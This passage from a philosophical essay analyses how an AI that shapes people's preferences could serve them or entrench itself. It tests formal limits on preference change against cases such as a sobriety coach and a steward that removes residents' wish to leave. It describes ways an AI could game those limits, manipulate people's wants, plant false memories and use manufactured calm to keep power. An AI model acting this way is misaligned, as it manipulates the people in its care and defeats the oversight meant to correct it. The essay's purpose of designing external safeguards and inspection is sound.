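The philosophers' conditions are hard to build into a machine. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran express similar ideas as limits on what an AI may do while it tries to improve someone's well-being. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. Their first limit concerns conflict between these layers:

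Σ γᵗ D_coh(θ_t, s_t) ≤ ε_coh

θ_t stands for all of a person's preferences at time t, and s_t for her circumstances and beliefs. D_coh measures how much the layers conflict in what they favor. The sum adds up this conflict over the period, γ can give later conflict less weight, and ε_coh is the amount designers tolerate. A job that supports someone's family but leaves her no time for them would add to the total.

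A keeper can satisfy this limit by removing preferences that conflict with the ones it cultivates. Suppose the resident's liking for the coast conflicts with her new attachment to the garden by 2 points a month, and the designers tolerate 10 points over a year. With γ = 1, the year's total is 24 if the keeper leaves her torn, but only 2 if it erases her liking for the coast after a month. An honest teacher, by contrast, may increase conflict. A farmer's daughter who discovers the cello might feel torn for years, and this could be part of growing up.

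The second limit concerns what she thinks of the result:

D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl

Here τ is the whole course of events, θ_T is her preferences at the end, and D_refl measures how much she would then wish that things had gone differently. Without further constraints, a limit on D_refl resembles the final-reward objective, and an AI can satisfy it in the same way. Suppose the limit, ε_refl, is 1 and the AI withholds the resident's trip to the coast. Her regret of 8 exceeds the limit, unless the AI has also lowered the value she places on the trip from 10 to 1.

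The third limit is meant to prevent such large changes. It compares her expected preferences under the AI's policy, π, with those under a baseline policy, π₀:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t])

Σ Δ(t) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every t

E is the expected value, and d measures the distance between the two sets of preferences. B limits the sum of these distances over time, and δ_max limits the distance at any one moment. Suppose the resident would still value the outing at 10 without the AI, and δ_max is 3. The AI can then lower that value only to 7. The trip is still worth 7 − 2 = 5 to her, so withholding it would cause a regret of 5 and break the second limit, the one on regret. The AI has to take her to the coast to comply, so the two limits together protect her much better than the second does alone.

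The formulas still leave some gaps. Kanwal and Tran intend δ_max to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits only her distance from the baseline, so a shift of 3 overnight counts the same as a shift of 3 over a year. The AI can also stay within the total B more easily by acting late. Over twelve months, a shift of 3 made in the first month and sustained adds 36 to the sum, while one made in the last month adds only 3. That gives an AI a reason to change people just before they judge it by their final preferences. Kanwal and Tran mention that designers could instead require endorsement over a longer period, which would reduce this advantage. Because the formula compares averages, an AI that tossed a coin to decide whether to raise or lower her liking by 5 would show no departure from the baseline.

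The choice of baseline matters even more. Kanwal and Tran suggest, for example, comparing an AI tutor with a human tutor rather than with no tutor. They acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate when a person is already heading for harm, as in addiction.

The proposal's limit on belief distortion would stop the lie about the road. Another limit, called empowerment, requires the AI to protect a person's future options and her ability to develop when it is unsure what she wants. Since this protection grows with the AI's uncertainty, a keeper could weaken it by making her wants simple and predictable.

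### Four cases

In the first case, a man who drinks too much asks an AI to help him stop. It helps him notice what triggers his cravings and find other company in the evenings, and he gradually loses the taste for drink. He can stop using the AI whenever he likes. In the second, an AI teacher plays music to a girl who never asked for it, and she comes to love the music.

The other two cases take place in the residence. In one, the residents grieve because an AI has taken over the powers of the council they used to elect. The AI talks with them about their loss and finds them new interests until the grief fades. In the last case, a steward correctly believes that life outside is harsher. It never locks the gate, but while the residents sleep, it removes their wish to leave and any objection to the change.

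| Criterion | Sobriety coach | Music teacher | Eased grief | Removed wish to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important options stay open (Feinberg) | Yes | Yes | Only if they can still regain their council | Formally, since the gate is open |
| The person works towards the new value (Callard) | Yes | Not at first | Only if they wanted to come to terms with the loss | No |
| She endorses the new desire (Frankfurt) | Yes | Probably | Probably | Yes |
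| The change does not bypass her ability to shape her values (Mele) | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the AI only talks and listens | No |
| She would not reject the desire on learning how it arose (Christman) | Yes | Probably | Unclear, since the AI gained from their calm | Yes, if we ask her afterwards |
| She directs the change and can stop it (Ammann) | Yes | In part | In part | No |
| Her preferences fit together (Kanwal and Tran) | Better than before | Perhaps worse for a time | Better than before | Better than before |
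| She endorses the outcome later (Kanwal and Tran) | Probably | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| She stays close to the baseline (Kanwal and Tran) | Not if the baseline is no coaching | Depends on what other teachers would do | Depends on how fast grief usually fades | No |

Counting how many criteria each case meets would be misleading. The case of the removed wish to leave meets Frankfurt's condition, coherence and later endorsement, while the coach the man asked for help moves him further from his likely future of drinking than a limit on such change would allow. That change is acceptable because he had asked for help, but a formula that measures only distance ignores his request.

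The hardest case is the AI easing the residents' grief. A counsellor who eases a family's grief after a death does not make the dead person less likely to return. But grief over a lost council can lead people to demand it back, so if the AI could restore the council, easing the grief also protects its own position. The residents' new calm would resemble an adaptive preference, except that the party that took away their options also helped them adapt.

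### What a capable keeper could arrange

An AI that can set people's attitudes could directly satisfy three of the tests, Frankfurt's condition, coherence and later endorsement, because these concern only what the person wants or thinks. It could meet Christman's condition by making her grateful for the way it changed her. Asking her earlier self avoids this problem. The Pareto criterion goes further by giving a veto to every self she could become, but it forbids many welcome changes.

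Callard, Mele and Ammann require something to have happened during the change. If a keeper dulled the resident's liking while she slept, it can't later make it true that she took part in the change. It can give her false memories of taking part, but an inspector with reliable records could expose them. A keeper that predicts people well enough can instead let her take part in a process whose outcome it foresees, as it could with the choir.

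Feinberg's requirement gives similarly limited protection, because an AI loses nothing by leaving an option open if it has made sure that nobody wants to take it.

The keeper can't satisfy the limit on departure from a baseline just by giving the resident more favourable attitudes, because the limit depends on how she would have developed under another policy. The keeper might still distort the estimate of that development, particularly if it supplies the data. So designers who want a safeguard against a very capable keeper need facts that it can't produce by changing the person in its care, and someone other than the AI to check them.

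### Evidence from outside the shaped mind

Whether an AI still serves the people it changes depends partly on who gains from the change. An AI can gain from someone's new preference and still serve that person, just as a piano teacher earns money when pupils learn to love the piano. It matters more whether the AI's own interest explains which preferences it cultivates.

Suppose independent doctors and advisers judge that 40 of 100 residents would do better elsewhere. The AI has changed how strongly 30 residents want to leave, and about 12 of those 30 are among the 40. If it acted for the residents' good, it should have made those 12 keener to go. If it made all 30 keener to stay, and would have lost resources with each departure, self-interest is the more likely explanation. The inspector should first check whether the residents who would do better elsewhere already wanted to leave, because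 a steward would then have had no reason to change them. She must also rely on advisers whose standards the AI has not shaped.

She can also find out whether people can refuse a change or reverse it. The man with the sobriety coach can end the sessions, and the girl can give up music when she has finished the course. The residents who went to sleep wanting to leave had no chance to refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes some philosophers who think that a person living under severe constraint lacks autonomy even if she freely chose it. Their critics reply that this view denies the autonomy of some ways of life just because they involve obedience, which seems unfair to a nun who has freely joined a strict order. Requiring only that she really be able to leave the convent is less demanding and doesn't condemn her choice to stay.

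A right to reverse a change gives a person little protection if only she can use it and the AI determines whether she will want to. A resident who no longer wants to leave won't ask to have that desire restored. People outside the AI's control would therefore need the power to pause its influence, and residents should get some chances to reconsider without anyone having to ask. For instance, if every resident spent a month elsewhere each year, even those with no wish to leave would see another way of living. This would burden people who dislike travel, so the rule would make sense only where an AI has great power over what people want. Kanwal and Tran similarly argue that systems with more influence should meet stricter requirements.

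Comparison also requires that some people remain outside the AI's influence. If an AI advises everyone in a country, people can only guess how their wants would have developed without it, and the AI may be best placed to make that guess. Keeping some communities apart would preserve the comparison, but their members would have to agree and might miss real benefits. The AI shouldn't choose or supply these communities, because it could make life there so miserable that the contentment of the people it advises looked like proof that it served them well.

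These facts don't replace a judgement about what is good for people, because an AI could gain nothing, let everyone leave and still encourage a foolish enthusiasm. But together, these facts limit how far an AI can hide a conflict between its interests and those of the people it looks after.

They also suggest how to distinguish a steward from a keeper. An AI that cultivates preferences acts as a steward and still serves people if there are good reasons for the change apart from their later approval, if its own advantage does not determine which preferences it encourages, and if those people or others acting for them can stop it. It begins to act as a keeper when it shapes people's preferences to secure its own position and then relies on their approval to keep that position.

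An AI that comforts the grieving residents may or may not be serving them. Suppose a charter requires the AI to return the council's powers after five years, and it comforts the residents while they wait. They get some relief, and the AI's power still ends on the agreed date. Suppose instead that it comforts them until hardly anyone misses the council, then holds a vote on whether to abolish the council for good. The conversations could be identical until the vote, but in the second case the AI uses the calm it produced as permission to stay in power.
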